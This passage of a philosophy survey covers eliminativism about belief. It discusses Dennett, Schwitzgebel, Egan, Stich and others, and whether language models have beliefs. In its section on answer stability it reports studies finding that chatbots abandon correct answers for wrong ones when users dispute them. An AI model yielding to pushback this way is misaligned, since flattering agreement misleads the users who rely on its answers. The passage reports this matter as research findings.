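The numbered list saves no bits once the noise reaches 10 percent. The best code still saves some at 33 percent, even after we add a few dozen bits to state the rule. At 50 percent no code saves any, so by Dennett's test that picture contains no bars, although the same program produced it.

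Dennett used the Game of Life to extend his argument from patterns of dots to minds. In the game, the squares of a grid switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, trillions of squares could work as a computer that plays chess. Someone who recognised that it was playing chess could predict its next move by working out what a good move would be, whereas someone who knew only the rule would have to calculate every square through hundreds of thousands of steps.

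Dennett thinks we save as much effort when we predict people. If a woman sees a brick flying towards her, she will duck. We can predict this easily from what she believes and wants, but not by following the light into her eyes and the signals along her nerves. A description of her beliefs and desires is much shorter than a description of every cell, and most of the predictions it gives are correct. Dennett concludes that the pattern is real, and he treats the mistaken predictions as noise. This is only an analogy, since nobody has counted the bits in a person's behaviour, but it explains how beliefs could be real without being objects in the head.

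Dennett also used the pictures against Fodor. He made similar bars by a different process, which scattered dots around five centres and then repeatedly gave all the dots in a small window the colour of the majority. Sharp edges appeared although no step drew them. Beliefs might similarly look separate because people have to describe a messy inner state in separate sentences. This possibility weakens the inference from successful prediction to inner sentences, but does not show that there are none.

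He replies to Churchland that to replace beliefs, neuroscience would need to do more than explain some of the noise. A description of every nerve cell would do that, but it would be nearly as long as the dot-by-dot list, and nobody would give up beliefs for it. Churchland was betting on a new description that is both more accurate and short enough to use.

On Dennett's view, two people could interpret a third, Ella, differently and predict her behavior equally well for years, yet disagree about a crucial case, such as whether she will take her own life. He holds that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs. Many people will find this harder to accept than the idea that beliefs are patterns.

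### Belief as a profile of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, is more specific about what the pattern consists of. He associates each belief with a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions, or tendencies, that we expect a believer to have. Sydney, who believes there is beer in the fridge, is disposed to go there when she wants a beer and to say yes if a guest asks whether she has any. She is also disposed to conclude that the fridge is not empty, and to feel surprised if she finds no beer. To have the belief is just to match the stereotype closely enough. No single disposition is necessary, and how close the match has to be depends on context.

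A stingy host may tell a thirsty guest that he has no beer and still believe that he has some. His denial does not count against the belief, because he would act like anyone else with that belief if the guest left. If he had understood the question and had no reason to lie, the same denial would suggest that he did not know about the beer.

Some people only partly match a stereotype. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but tend to act as if their own were superior. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that they believe in equality or that they don't. A theory of inner sentences seems to require one or the other. These cases do not settle the dispute, because a realist can reply that such a person has the sentence in his belief box but other states sometimes override it. Moore and Botterill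 (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also doubt that the cases favour Schwitzgebel.

Another objection is that dispositions explain too little. If believing there is beer in the fridge partly consists in being disposed to go there, then "She went because she believed it" sounds like "The salt dissolved because it was soluble." Dennett answers a similar worry with the example of a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". It will attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, and what passers-by understand by it matters more than its lettering. Their resulting beliefs therefore make a testable difference, and he thinks a causal power is no more than this. His answer is less helpful when either of two beliefs or desires would have led to the same action.

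### Whether common sense requires separate inner states

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan defends a position she calls minimalism, which lies between Dennett's and Fodor's. She agrees with Fodor that common sense treats beliefs as inner causes of behaviour, but argues that it includes no view about how the brain produces beliefs. By about the age of six, children can competently explain people by their beliefs and desires, and there is no evidence that they have any opinion about the structure of inner causes. Adults largely agree about who believes what, even though most have no idea what beliefs are made of.

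Ramsey and colleagues inferred that a proposition has no causal role of its own in Network A because no separate part of the network stores it. Egan replies that something can have a distinct role in one science without matching anything distinctive in a more basic one. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a cause, but whose structure she thought was unlikely to matter to biochemists. The example is a poor one, because biochemists had already traced the condition to a change in a single letter of DNA. Her general point still holds, since purchases can cause a shortage even though physics has no category for purchases.

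Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, presents the eliminativist with a dilemma. If common sense requires only that some mechanism produce states that act as beliefs do, a distributed network could be that mechanism, and finding one in the brain would not refute common sense. If common sense requires inner sentences built out of parts, a network could refute it, but Bogdan finds no evidence for such a strong requirement.

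We can attribute the belief that the sand is hot to David whether he is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee, and whatever language he speaks, if any. We also say both "She saw the boat" and "She saw that it was a boat", and nobody infers that people have one visual system for objects and another for facts. So the grammar of an attribution is a poor guide to what the people who make it think is in the head.

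Egan and Bogdan's strongest argument concerns Henry, who forgets one thing and nothing else. People understand this story without any theory of storage, and the four-weight network showed that a system can lose one memory even if all its memories share the same weights. Egan adds that the story exaggerates, because in her version Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone and so must also forget that nobody can reach him on it.

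Ramsey and colleagues have a stronger argument in the examples of Clouseau and Alice. Alice would have gone to her office for either of her two reasons, so her disposition to go does not show which desire moved her. Her other dispositions, such as being disappointed if her assistant is away, may help, but either desire could produce that disappointment. If there is always a fact about which desire she acted on, it seems to be a fact about what happened inside her. Dennett can deny that there is always such a fact, but this conflicts somewhat with common sense. Egan can accept that there is, but then the two desires must differ in some way in how they act inside Alice. Common sense therefore seems to require a little more about what happens inside a person than Bogdan allows, though much less than a language of thought.

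### Block's lookup-table machine

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that seems to show that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Its programmers store a sensible reply to every possible opening of a typed conversation, then to every possible continuation, up to an hour. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would talk as sensibly as its programmers, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. His argument applies equally to belief.

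Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token messages. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, that would leave 10⁸², more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). Block knew the machine was impossible in practice, but his argument requires only that it be conceivable. Because there are so many possible messages, any real system that converses well must do something other than look up whole conversations. This includes language models, whose weights could not store so many replies.

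A defender of Dennett can also accept that the machine would have beliefs. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel points out that if only behaviour matters, even a solid block of balsa wood that somehow always acted like a believer would have beliefs. In his own theory, however, feelings such as surprise are part of the stereotype of belief, so a machine without conscious experience would be at best an in-between case.

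Schwitzgebel defends ignoring deeper structure by asking why we care what people believe. Suppose Trina believes a garment is hideous, while Jordan acts, feels and reasons just as she does but has a very different inner design. We could say that Jordan only "schmelieves" it, but we would then want a word for what the two have in common, and we would use that word for almost every purpose. This argument is persuasive for an alien who thinks and feels, but less so for Block's machine, because we also care whether someone worked out an answer or merely had it ready.

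Egan allows one exception that goes beyond behaviour. She imagines a robot that acts exactly like a person because Martian scientists control its movements and speech remotely. She denies that it has beliefs, since its behaviour results from the Martians' beliefs. This exception does not clearly apply to Block's machine, because its programmers finish their work before anyone talks to it. One could extend the exception by requiring that a system's own processing make its replies sensible. A strictly behavioural view has to resist this requirement because it concerns inner process, but many kinds of network could meet it without storing separate sentences.

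### Applying the view to language models

Because nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious, Schwitzgebel introduces "belief*", which is like belief but leaves out conscious experience. Roughly, a language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it:

- consistently gives this answer when someone asks,
- often relies on it in answering related questions,
- rarely denies it or claims not to know, and
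- usually draws the obvious conclusions from it.

In 2023 Schwitzgebel suggested to GPT-4 that the capital of France was Nice. GPT-4 disagreed, and it suggested other cities for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. He thought it might believe* that Paris is the capital, but not that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. He predicts that people will eventually drop the asterisk.

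*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly treats everyday practice as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to attribute beliefs and desires to language models. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that this approach attributes mental states too freely. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behavior by saying that it wants a clean floor, but DeVita thinks this misdescribes what is going on. Dennett's test partly answers this objection. A few rules about dust and obstacles would predict the vacuum cleaner's behavior just as well, so attributing a desire to it barely simplifies prediction, whereas nobody has a comparably short set of rules for predicting a language model. DeVita also worries that such words lead people to imagine a human psychology, which Dennett's test does not address.

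Murray Shanahan had given a similar warning in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He compared Bob, a man who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda, with BOT, a simple question-answering system that gives the same answer. Bob can look at a map or argue with a friend, while the model inside BOT only computes which words are likely to come next. Shanahan concluded that BOT does not really have beliefs. Some readers took this to mean that no system built on a language model could have any.

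Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejected that reading, saying he was discussing how to use the word "belief". He argued that the word was originally used of creatures that find things out and change what they do accordingly. A simple chatbot asked whether a pot is full of water cannot go and look. The word becomes more appropriate as a system gains images, web searches, the ability to run programs and perhaps a body. Many current systems have several of these, so his example of BOT no longer describes them well. His criterion concerns what a system can do, so it is also largely neutral about architecture.

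### Whether the answers are stable enough

On a dispositional view, unstable answers count directly against belief, because belief consists of fairly steady dispositions. A strange architecture counts against belief only if it makes those dispositions unsteady. But not every change of answer matters, and Schwitzgebel's discussion of the stingy host helps show which ones do.

When a user asks a model to play a character, such as someone who thinks the earth is flat, its lines are usually no more evidence of a belief* than an actor's, provided that the model returns to its usual answers afterwards. What models say about themselves is harder to judge. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that developers trained some commercial models to deny firmly that they are conscious, and left others freer to discuss it. A trained denial could still express a belief* if the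 model kept to it across many situations, but it would be poor evidence about whether the model is conscious.

A model with a settled opinion should give the same answer when a question is harmlessly reworded. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked leading models questions about cultural values and found that the answers varied greatly with the format of the question. The models also behaved erratically when prompted to take a particular culture's perspective. Models whose answers vary this much do not have settled opinions on these questions, whatever their inner architecture.

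Changing an answer under pressure does not always count against belief, since a believer should change her mind when she hears a good argument. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three chatbots questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed the answers. The models changed their answers to agree with the objection in 58 percent of cases. In about 44 percent of all cases, they went from a wrong answer to a right one, which may just show that they accepted a correction. In the other 15 percent or so, they gave up a right answer for a wrong one, which is stronger evidence against a settled belief. Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found that models gave too much weight to disagreement compared with agreement. The models were also more likely to keep their first answer when it was still in the prompt, so some of their steadiness may depend on its being there.

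In the dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026), someone objects to the word "beliefs" in a talk about language models. The speaker replies that it is not clear that people's beliefs are consistent either, since their answers depend on how researchers ask. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect consistency, but a person who says yes to one wording and no to another may also lack a settled belief on the matter.

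Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Stability can also differ by subject within the same model. A model may keep answering "Paris" under every kind of questioning but give inconsistent answers about cultural values. A dispositional account would then attribute to it a belief* about Paris but not one about cultural values.

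## Whether folk psychology can be eliminated at all

For Dennett, Schwitzgebel and Egan, having beliefs requires very little of what goes on inside the brain, so discoveries about the brain could hardly show that beliefs don't exist. Other critics argue that eliminativism can be rejected without looking at the evidence. Some say that folk psychology is not a theory and so cannot be false, while others say that nobody can assert that there are no beliefs without having a belief.

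### Whether folk psychology is a theory

The theory-theory is the view that everyday psychology is a theory. Sellars supported it with a story about ancestors who could talk only about public objects and events. A genius called Jones notices that people act intelligently even when they are silent, and he explains this by positing inner episodes that resemble speech. The others learn to apply his theory to their neighbours, and later to report their own thoughts without first observing their own behaviour. Sellars knew the story was fiction. He used it to argue that these people would talk about their thoughts just as we do but could still be mistaken about them.

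An obvious difficulty with calling folk psychology a theory is that hardly anyone can state it. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, draw an answer from cognitive science. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say which rule it breaks, and many linguists explain this by saying that speakers know the rules unconsciously. People might have an unconscious theory of one another's minds in the same way.

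Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman argued in the 1980s that people may not need such a theory, because they can use their own minds as models. Someone who wonders whether a friend will find the soup too salty can taste it herself. She doesn't need a theory of taste if her tongue is like her friend's. To predict what Sydney will do, we imagine wanting a beer and thinking there is one in the fridge. We run our own decision-making on these pretend states, but instead of acting on the result, we expect Sydney to act on it.

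Simulation theorists and theory-theorists have both appealed to research on children. Three-year-olds have trouble understanding that someone else has a false belief. Gordon took this to support the simulation account, since a child who uses her own mind as a model may forget to adjust it and so attribute her own knowledge to everyone. Theory-theorists reply that children go through stages like those of someone acquiring a theory, and seem to attribute beliefs to themselves in the same way as to others. People may well use both simulation and a theory.

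In 1992 Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued that if the simulation account is right, eliminativism fails, because there is no theory of mind to be false. Stich later changed his view. He and Ravenscroft point out that "folk psychology" can mean two things. On what they call the internal reading, it is whatever is stored in people's heads that enables them to describe, explain and predict one another. On the external reading, it is a theory that systematises the generalisations people readily accept, such as that someone at a bar who wants a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one. An external theory need not be in anyone's head, just as a linguist's grammar might fit every judgment speakers make without being the mechanism that produces them.

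If the simulation account is right, folk psychology in the internal sense does not exist. But people still accept the generalisation about the beer, and that generalisation could be false. Stich and Ravenscroft conclude that the eliminativist would only have to adopt the external reading.

The internal reading is risky for eliminativists even if the simulation account is wrong. People might store only instructions for making predictions, and instructions are neither true nor false, though they can still presuppose something false, as an exorcist's manual presupposes that there are demons. Or people might store their psychological knowledge in a neural network that nobody could translate into a definite set of sentences, in which case calling that knowledge false would make no clear sense.

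This is a problem for the argument about distributed networks. If human memory is a network that stores no proposition separately, then people's knowledge of psychology is presumably stored that way too. On the internal reading, folk psychology would then contain no claims. Anyone who accepts Ramsey and colleagues' premise about memory should therefore take their conclusion to be about folk psychology in the external sense.

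The external reading has its own disadvantage, because there may be several equally simple ways to systematise what people accept, each with different underlying concepts. An eliminativist who refuted one would not have refuted the rest. This matters less if she attacks a claim that every version would include, such as that beliefs cause actions.

Other critics say that when we attribute beliefs to people, we hold them to standards. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it rains, but still sets out for the match. We conclude that she is being inconsistent, not that the rule connecting these beliefs is wrong. When we tell her so, she will probably turn back. Victoria McGeer calls this the regulative side of folk psychology. In her view, people are predictable partly because they learn to behave as someone with their beliefs ought to.

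Churchland answered an earlier version of this objection in 1981. He argued that folk psychology's laws rely on logic only in the way that the gas law relies on arithmetic, and nobody thinks the gas law sets a standard that gases ought to meet. We value most of the patterns that folk psychology describes, but not all of them. For example, people who badly want something and learn that they cannot have it are usually devastated, though few of us admire them for it. He also thought that the everyday standard of rationality was superficial, and that a mature neuroscience would give us a better one.

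Standards cannot be false, but applying one to somebody usually involves a claim that can be. A law against witchcraft, for example, is neither true nor false, but a court that convicts a woman under it falsely claims that she is a witch. On the external reading, the regulative account therefore protects only principles about how people ought to think. On the internal reading, it leaves open whether people also have a stored theory of how others actually think.

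The regulative account is more useful for explaining why folk psychology works. If people train one another to act as believers should, predictions based on the beliefs we attribute to them will often come true, whatever is going on in their heads. This makes it harder to infer separate inner states from successful prediction, as Fodor would need to. But it gives an eliminativist less reason to dismiss the success as luck or forced interpretation.

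Kathleen Wilkes and R. A. Sharpe objected that people use folk psychology for much more than explanation. "I think that dog bites" is usually a warning, and "I intend to pay you back" may be a promise. Eliminativists typically grant this and reply that a theory can have other uses and still be false. A medieval priest who called a man possessed may have been warning the village, even though there was no demon. The objection therefore does not affect either reading.

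Eliminativists can make their case even if folk psychology is not a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is enough that nothing fits our concept of belief, and even someone who predicts people entirely by simulation has such a concept. The states her decision-making uses might be quite unlike beliefs, even though she thinks of them as beliefs.

Mental fictionalists, such as Adam Toon, deny that people think of beliefs as real inner states. They say that attributing a belief to someone is a kind of make-believe, like saying that an athlete is "on fire", so science could no more refute it than refute a metaphor. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that people do not seem to be pretending. It would be absurd for a lawyer to argue that her client cannot have acted on the beliefs the prosecution alleges because beliefs are never real. Pretending also seems to require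 mental representations, so a fictionalist who denies they exist must explain pretence in some other way.

Wright (1993) warns in *Eliminative Materialism: Going Concern or Passing Fancy?* that denying that folk psychology is a theory may concede too much. If everyday explanations describe the real causes of behaviour, then folk psychology is a theory, and evidence can count against it. If they do not, folk psychology looks like only a useful way of talking, and an eliminativist can let people keep it. Dennett would reject this choice, because he thinks beliefs are real patterns in behaviour even if they are not hidden causes. But his defence depends on his account of patterns, because denying that folk psychology is a theory would not be enough alone.

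### Whether anyone can assert that there are no beliefs

In 1925 C. D. Broad argued that this kind of materialism contradicts itself, because it implies that people misjudge what minds are like, and a misjudgment is a mental state. Critics today more often argue that anyone who sincerely asserts "There are no beliefs" must believe it, so there is at least one belief.

The sentence itself is not contradictory, and it was presumably true before there was any life. The supposed conflict is between the sentence and the act of asserting it, as when someone says aloud, "I am not speaking."

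Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism about Content*, replies that this argument begs the question. The eliminativist can speak while rejecting the folk theory of what she is doing when she speaks, so her critics cannot assume that she is expressing a belief. Alexander Rosenberg, a more recent eliminativist, complained that critics still made the same argument against him even though he had deliberately avoided the phrase "I believe that". Feser (2009), in *Rosenberg responds to his critics*, answers that eliminativists who avoid the word "belief" always end up relying on some other concept that leads to the same incoherence.

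Baker (1987), in *Saving Belief*, extended the argument to other concepts of this kind and called the denial of belief "cognitive suicide". One line of her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone can have good grounds for accepting a thesis only if she can be in a state that has the thesis as its content.
2. If eliminativism is true, nobody is ever in such a state.
3. So if eliminativism is true, nobody can have good grounds for accepting it.

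This shows only that nobody could reasonably accept eliminativism even if it were true. Baker also considered whether eliminativists might replace assertion with a successor concept. She required the successor to distinguish assertions from other noises without mentioning the content of anyone's mental states. It would also need to distinguish lies from honest mistakes, which we usually do by asking what the speaker believed.

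Paul Churchland answered the self-refutation charge with a parallel that he credits to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people thought that a vital spirit made living things alive. If someone denied this, a vitalist could have replied that if he were right, he would have no vital spirit, so he would be dead and his words would be meaningless. This is a bad argument because it assumes that life requires a vital spirit, which is what the speaker denies.

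The parallel with vitalism represents the simple argument about assertion fairly. Both sides agree that the eliminativist has said something, but disagree about what saying something involves. The parallel also shows that she doesn't need to have a replacement theory ready, since nobody in the seventeenth century could have explained life by chemistry. A critic might object that belief is part of the definition of assertion, whereas vital spirit was never part of the definition of life, but a committed vitalist could have claimed that it was.

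The parallel with vitalism works less well when the eliminativist denies that anything has content. The anti-vitalist could give up vital spirit and still use words such as "true" and "mistaken" to state his case, but someone who denies all content has to explain these words too. Not every eliminativist denies all content. Ramsey and colleagues' argument is about whether beliefs are separate from one another, and Churchland's state-space semantics gives inner states another kind of content.

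Paul Boghossian's 1990 argument is directed at those who do deny content altogether. A sentence's truth condition is how things would have to be for the sentence to be true, and Boghossian took having a truth condition to be the core of having content. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Content and Justification* outlines a simple version of his argument, which goes like this:

1. Nothing has a truth condition.
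2. So every sentence that attributes a truth condition to something is false.
3. A sentence can be false only if it has a truth condition.
4. So some sentences do have truth conditions, which contradicts the first premise.

Devitt replies that the argument confuses two notions of truth. Robust truth is a real property of sentences that helps to explain thought and language. In the deflationary sense, to call "Snow is white" true is only to say that snow is white, and the word "true" is just a convenience, useful for things like agreeing with everything someone said. The eliminativist denies that sentences have robust truth conditions. She can still call the opposing view false in the deflationary sense, because this only repeats her denial. Or she can avoid the words "true" and "false" and say that the claims she rejects have some other defect, such as that the evidence counts against them.

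An eliminativist might instead say that attributions of content do not state facts at all. A. J. Ayer held a similar view of ethics. He thought "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "You stole that money", and that the rest expresses disapproval. Boghossian argued that this way out also fails:

1. If attributions of truth conditions do not state facts, "has the truth condition that *p*" does not refer to a property.
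2. Whether a sentence is true depends partly on its truth condition, so "true" does not refer to a property either.
3. But these attributions are meaningful sentences, and any meaningful declarative sentence can be true or false in the deflationary sense.
4. So to deny that they can be true or false, the eliminativist needs a robust notion of truth, on which "true" does refer to a property.

Wright thinks the second and fourth steps conflict only if there are facts about which sentences state facts. Someone who denies that there are facts about content has to deny this as well. She can call sentences that state facts "true" and acceptable sentences of other kinds merely "correct". This is consistent, but by her own account, her claim that there are no facts about content is then only "correct", so she cannot present it as a discovery about how the world is.

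Although Devitt defends eliminativism from the charge of incoherence, he thinks it is implausible. Eliminativists need a very strong argument against folk psychology, and another way to describe, explain and predict what people think and say. In 1990 he thought nobody had come close to providing either. Position in activation space might supply some of the missing vocabulary, but state-space semantics does not yet explain what it is for a whole claim to be true. Eliminativists can deny that assertion and truth involve beliefs, but they have not said in any detail what else these involve. That omission seems to be what remains of the self-refutation objection.

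Language models seem to be a counterexample to the premise that meaningful assertion requires belief. When a model writes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, a reader can understand the sentence and check it on a map, although many philosophers deny that the model believes anything. Churchland discussed a version of this premise in which a statement is a meaningless string of marks unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. That version is wrong if the model has neither.

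But a sentence can be meaningful without its producer asserting anything, as when a machine prints a train ticket. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) considers whether chatbots can make assertions and whether some of their current output already counts. It finds strong arguments on both sides and proposes an intermediate category, proto-assertion, which draws on how children learn to assert.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI Assertion*, give two requirements for being able to assert. A system's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think the model still fails the second. They also discuss cases in which an AI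 system produces an assertion on a person's behalf. If an airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund, the claim may be the airline's.

Neither requirement mentions belief. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, an eliminativist has at least the outline of an account of assertion that does not start from belief, even though current models do not satisfy it. Robert Brandom's view, which Schlangen (2025) quotes in a lecture, could give her another. For Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment, which is a social status, and others may ask the speaker to justify the claim.

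Both accounts still rely on a community whose members hold one another responsible. In Brandom's account, a speaker is committed because others treat her as committed, and we would naturally say that they believe she has made a claim. Eliminativists would have to describe this treatment without mentioning beliefs, which is the same task Devitt said they face.

People can assert things they don't believe, as a stingy host does when he lies to a guest that he has no beer. Critics of eliminativism should therefore claim only that assertion requires a speaker who is capable of belief, or a community in which people generally have beliefs. Language models might be counterexamples to the first claim if they really make assertions and lack beliefs, but both points are disputed.

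Language models are not counterexamples to the claim about communities, because they learned their words from people. Wright suggests that words have meaning by convention, and that conventions depend on the beliefs and intentions of those who follow them. On this view, a model's sentences could get their meaning from human speakers even if the model believed nothing. To refute this view, eliminativists would need a meaningful language none of whose speakers had ever had a belief. They think every human language is an example, but they cannot use this against their critics without assuming eliminativism.

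## How theories of reference affect the verdict

Even if eliminativists show that folk psychology is badly wrong about beliefs, it does not follow that there are no beliefs. People were once badly wrong about the planets, but the planets still existed. Stich, who had once defended this kind of argument himself, pointed out the gap in 1991. To close it, the eliminativist seems to need an account of what makes a word such as "belief" refer to something.

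### Belief as whatever plays the role

David Lewis proposed in 1972 that ordinary mental words get their meaning from platitudes, which are things that nearly everyone accepts about the mind. Here is a tiny folk psychology with only three of them:

1. When a drink is in plain view, a person usually comes to believe that it is there.
2. After hours without drinking, a person usually comes to want a drink.
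3. A person who wants a drink, and believes there is one in a certain place, tends to go there.

We can remove the mental words by saying that there are two kinds of state, B and D. A drink in plain view usually puts a person in a B-state, hours without drinking usually put her in a D-state, and the two together tend to send her to the drink. If *T*(B, D) stands for this whole description, then

belief = the B such that, for some D, *T*(B, D).

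Belief is whatever plays the first role, and desire is whatever plays the second. If nothing plays the first role, "belief" refers to nothing.

Real folk psychology has far more platitudes, such as Lycan's example that people don't like having their toes stepped on. Some of these platitudes are probably false. If a single mistake were enough to show that there are no beliefs, the same reasoning would show that hardly anything exists, since nearly every theory we now accept probably contains mistakes. Stich calls this absurd result "pan-eliminativism". Lewis avoided it by letting a word refer to whatever comes close enough to playing the role the theory describes.

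This raises the question of which platitudes matter most. Ann Wilbur MacKenzie suggested that linguists might discover what "believe" implies, and that neuroscientists might then find that nobody meets the requirement. Lycan replied that success in either half of this plan makes success in the other unlikely. For example, "If someone believes that *p*, then, other things being equal, she is disposed to assert that *p*" may well be true by definition, but scientists could hardly show that nobody has such dispositions. They might show that no brain state has the content that *p*, but the meaning of "believe" implies nothing about brains.

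Propositional modularity has the second problem. Researchers could discover that memories are not separate. But Egan and Bogdan understand the word "belief" as well as anyone, and they deny that having beliefs requires separate inner states. The requirement might still be hidden in the word's meaning, but an eliminativist would have to argue for this.

### Belief as something people have misdescribed

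Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke developed a different account, the causal-historical theory of reference. On their account, people introduce a word for something they have come across and pass the word on to others, who use it for the same thing. The word can still refer to that thing even if most of what people say about it is false. For example, Aristotle was talking about water even though he wrongly thought it was an element.

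Suppose neuroscientists discover that human memory is a distributed network of the kind Ramsey and colleagues described. The network's weights store what a person has learned and guide what she does, but no single item of information can affect her behavior or be lost on its own.

If we accept the descriptive account and treat separateness as an essential part of the role, nothing comes close to playing it, so nobody has ever had a belief. On the causal-historical account, people introduced "belief" for whatever it was in their neighbours that recorded what they had seen and guided what they did. That turns out to be some state of the network. Beliefs therefore exist, and people were wrong to think of them as separate. The discovery is the same in both cases, and the verdicts differ only because of the theory of reference. (Someone who accepts the descriptive account but gives separateness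 little weight could also conclude that beliefs exist.)

Lycan took the causal-historical view in 1988. In a passage that Stich quotes, he said he would give up "fairly large chunks" of common-sense psychology before concluding that people were not talking about belief at all. He expected "belief" to refer to "some kind of information-bearing inner state of a sentient being". People would have such states even if their memories were distributed networks. However much information a language model stored, it would have no beliefs in Lycan's sense unless it were sentient.

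Ramsey, Stich and Garon objected that such a liberal view would also save phlogiston, since we could say that phlogiston exists, that we now call it oxygen, and that earlier chemists were wrong about a lot of things. The three thought the right theory of reference must be stricter than Lycan's but less strict than one that requires nearly every description to be true.

Cohnitz (2007) points out in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?* that some terms in mistaken theories refer to nothing, even on the causal-historical account. The objection would succeed if every such term referred to something. He imagines an astronomer who posits a new star to explain some puzzling data that are really due to a measuring error. There is no star for the name to refer to, and it would be silly to say that the name refers to the error. "Phlogiston" may have failed to refer in the same way, since chemists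 introduced it for a substance that leaves burning things, and there is no such substance. Philip Kitcher has argued that "dephlogisticated air", by contrast, sometimes referred to oxygen.

The causal-historical account does not by itself show that beliefs exist, because it leaves open whether there was anything suitable for the word "belief" to pick out. As Cohnitz reads him, Lycan thought there was something suitable because of what he expected psychologists to find. The account also has trouble with theoretical terms. Physicists introduced "quark" for particles they had conjectured but not detected, so a description must have helped fix what the word meant. If beliefs are also theoretical posits, the same may be true of "belief".

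### Why Stich changed his mind

Lycan's reply convinced Stich that he had been taking a theory of reference for granted. The obvious next step was to find out which theory was right, but he could not see what would make one right.

One possibility was that a theory of reference should capture the unstated principles behind people's judgments about what words refer to. According to Cohnitz, Stich tried to collect such judgments. He told people what Democritus said about atoms, or what Mendel said about genes, and what scientists say now, then asked whether Democritus or Mendel had been referring to the same things. The first hundred or so responses showed so little agreement that he dropped the project. The other possibility was that linguists, psychologists and historians of science should adopt whichever theory is most useful to them. But they might choose different theories, and it would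 be odd for physicists to wait for their choice before deciding whether black holes exist.

In 1991 Stich drew two surprising conclusions. If people's principles about reference give no answer for words in badly mistaken theories, and folk psychology is such a theory, then "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false. If the principles do give an answer, the answer isn't worth caring about, because reference is only the one people happen to use among many possible ways to match words with things. Under another, which he called REFERENCE*, "believes that *p*" might apply to many people.

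John Searle and Christopher Gauker persuaded him that the second argument must be wrong, because it would make the existence of black holes equally uninteresting. Cohnitz explains the mistake. "Black hole" means what it does by historical accident, but whether anything in the universe fits that meaning is not an accident of the same kind.

In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich concluded that both sides were wrong to argue from a theory of reference. Such an argument needs a further premise, that beliefs exist if and only if the word "belief" refers to something. Stich was sure that this premise was true but doubted that anyone could show that a substantive theory of reference, such as Lewis's or Putnam's, made it true. To check a theory against the word "belief", we would apparently have to know already whether there are beliefs. Someone who adopts a theory of reference because it gives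 the verdict she wants cannot then use it to support that verdict. Jackson (2009), in *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference*, describes Stich's solution as rejecting the step that brought reference into the dispute.

### Whether arguments from reference are fallacious

In 1998, Michael Bishop and Stich extended this criticism to other parts of philosophy. They said that using a theory of reference to draw conclusions about what exists, which they called "the flight to reference", always leaves out the same premise.

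Cohnitz replies that the theories already imply the missing premise. On the descriptive account, "belief" refers if something fits the descriptions speakers associate with the word, and beliefs exist under the same condition. One can be true without the other only if we use one theory to decide whether the word refers and another to decide whether beliefs exist. This seems right, and it also helps with the charge of circularity, since philosophers can test a theory of reference on words such as "water" and "phlogiston" before they apply it to "belief". However, the reply does not establish which theory is correct.

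Stich then attacked arguments from reference with experimental evidence. Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich had gathered it in 2004 from 31 students at Rutgers University and 41 in Hong Kong. In two of their stories, all that a speaker believes about a man is that he made a discovery, but someone else really made it. The students said which of the two men the speaker was talking about. In the other two stories, nobody fits the description that people associate with a name, as might be true of Jonah and the whale. Each student scored from 0 to 2 on each type of story, according to how many answers fitted the causal-historical theory.

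| Type of story | Rutgers average | Hong Kong average |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else fits the description | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Nobody fits the description | 1.23 | 1.32 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. The same four researchers later argued that philosophers cannot assume everyone shares one theory of reference. "Beliefs exist" might be true when one philosopher says it and false when another does, and neither would know whether they really disagreed. The researchers thought it better to give up arguments from reference.

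The experiments do not support this conclusion very well. As Cohnitz points out, they tested names of people, while "belief" is a general term. The two groups also gave similar answers about the second type of story, which is closer to the dispute about belief because eliminativists say that nothing fits the word. Even if philosophers did understand "beliefs exist" differently, they could discover this and avoid the disputed word. An eliminativist could say instead that nothing plays the causal role that folk psychology assigns to belief.

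Cohnitz also doubts that anyone made the bad arguments Stich was attacking, though he accepts Stich's account of his own early argument. Few eliminativists explicitly used a theory of reference as a premise, and Lycan's confidence that beliefs exist did not rest on one. This is a fair defence of these philosophers, but it does not fill the gap in the argument for eliminativism.

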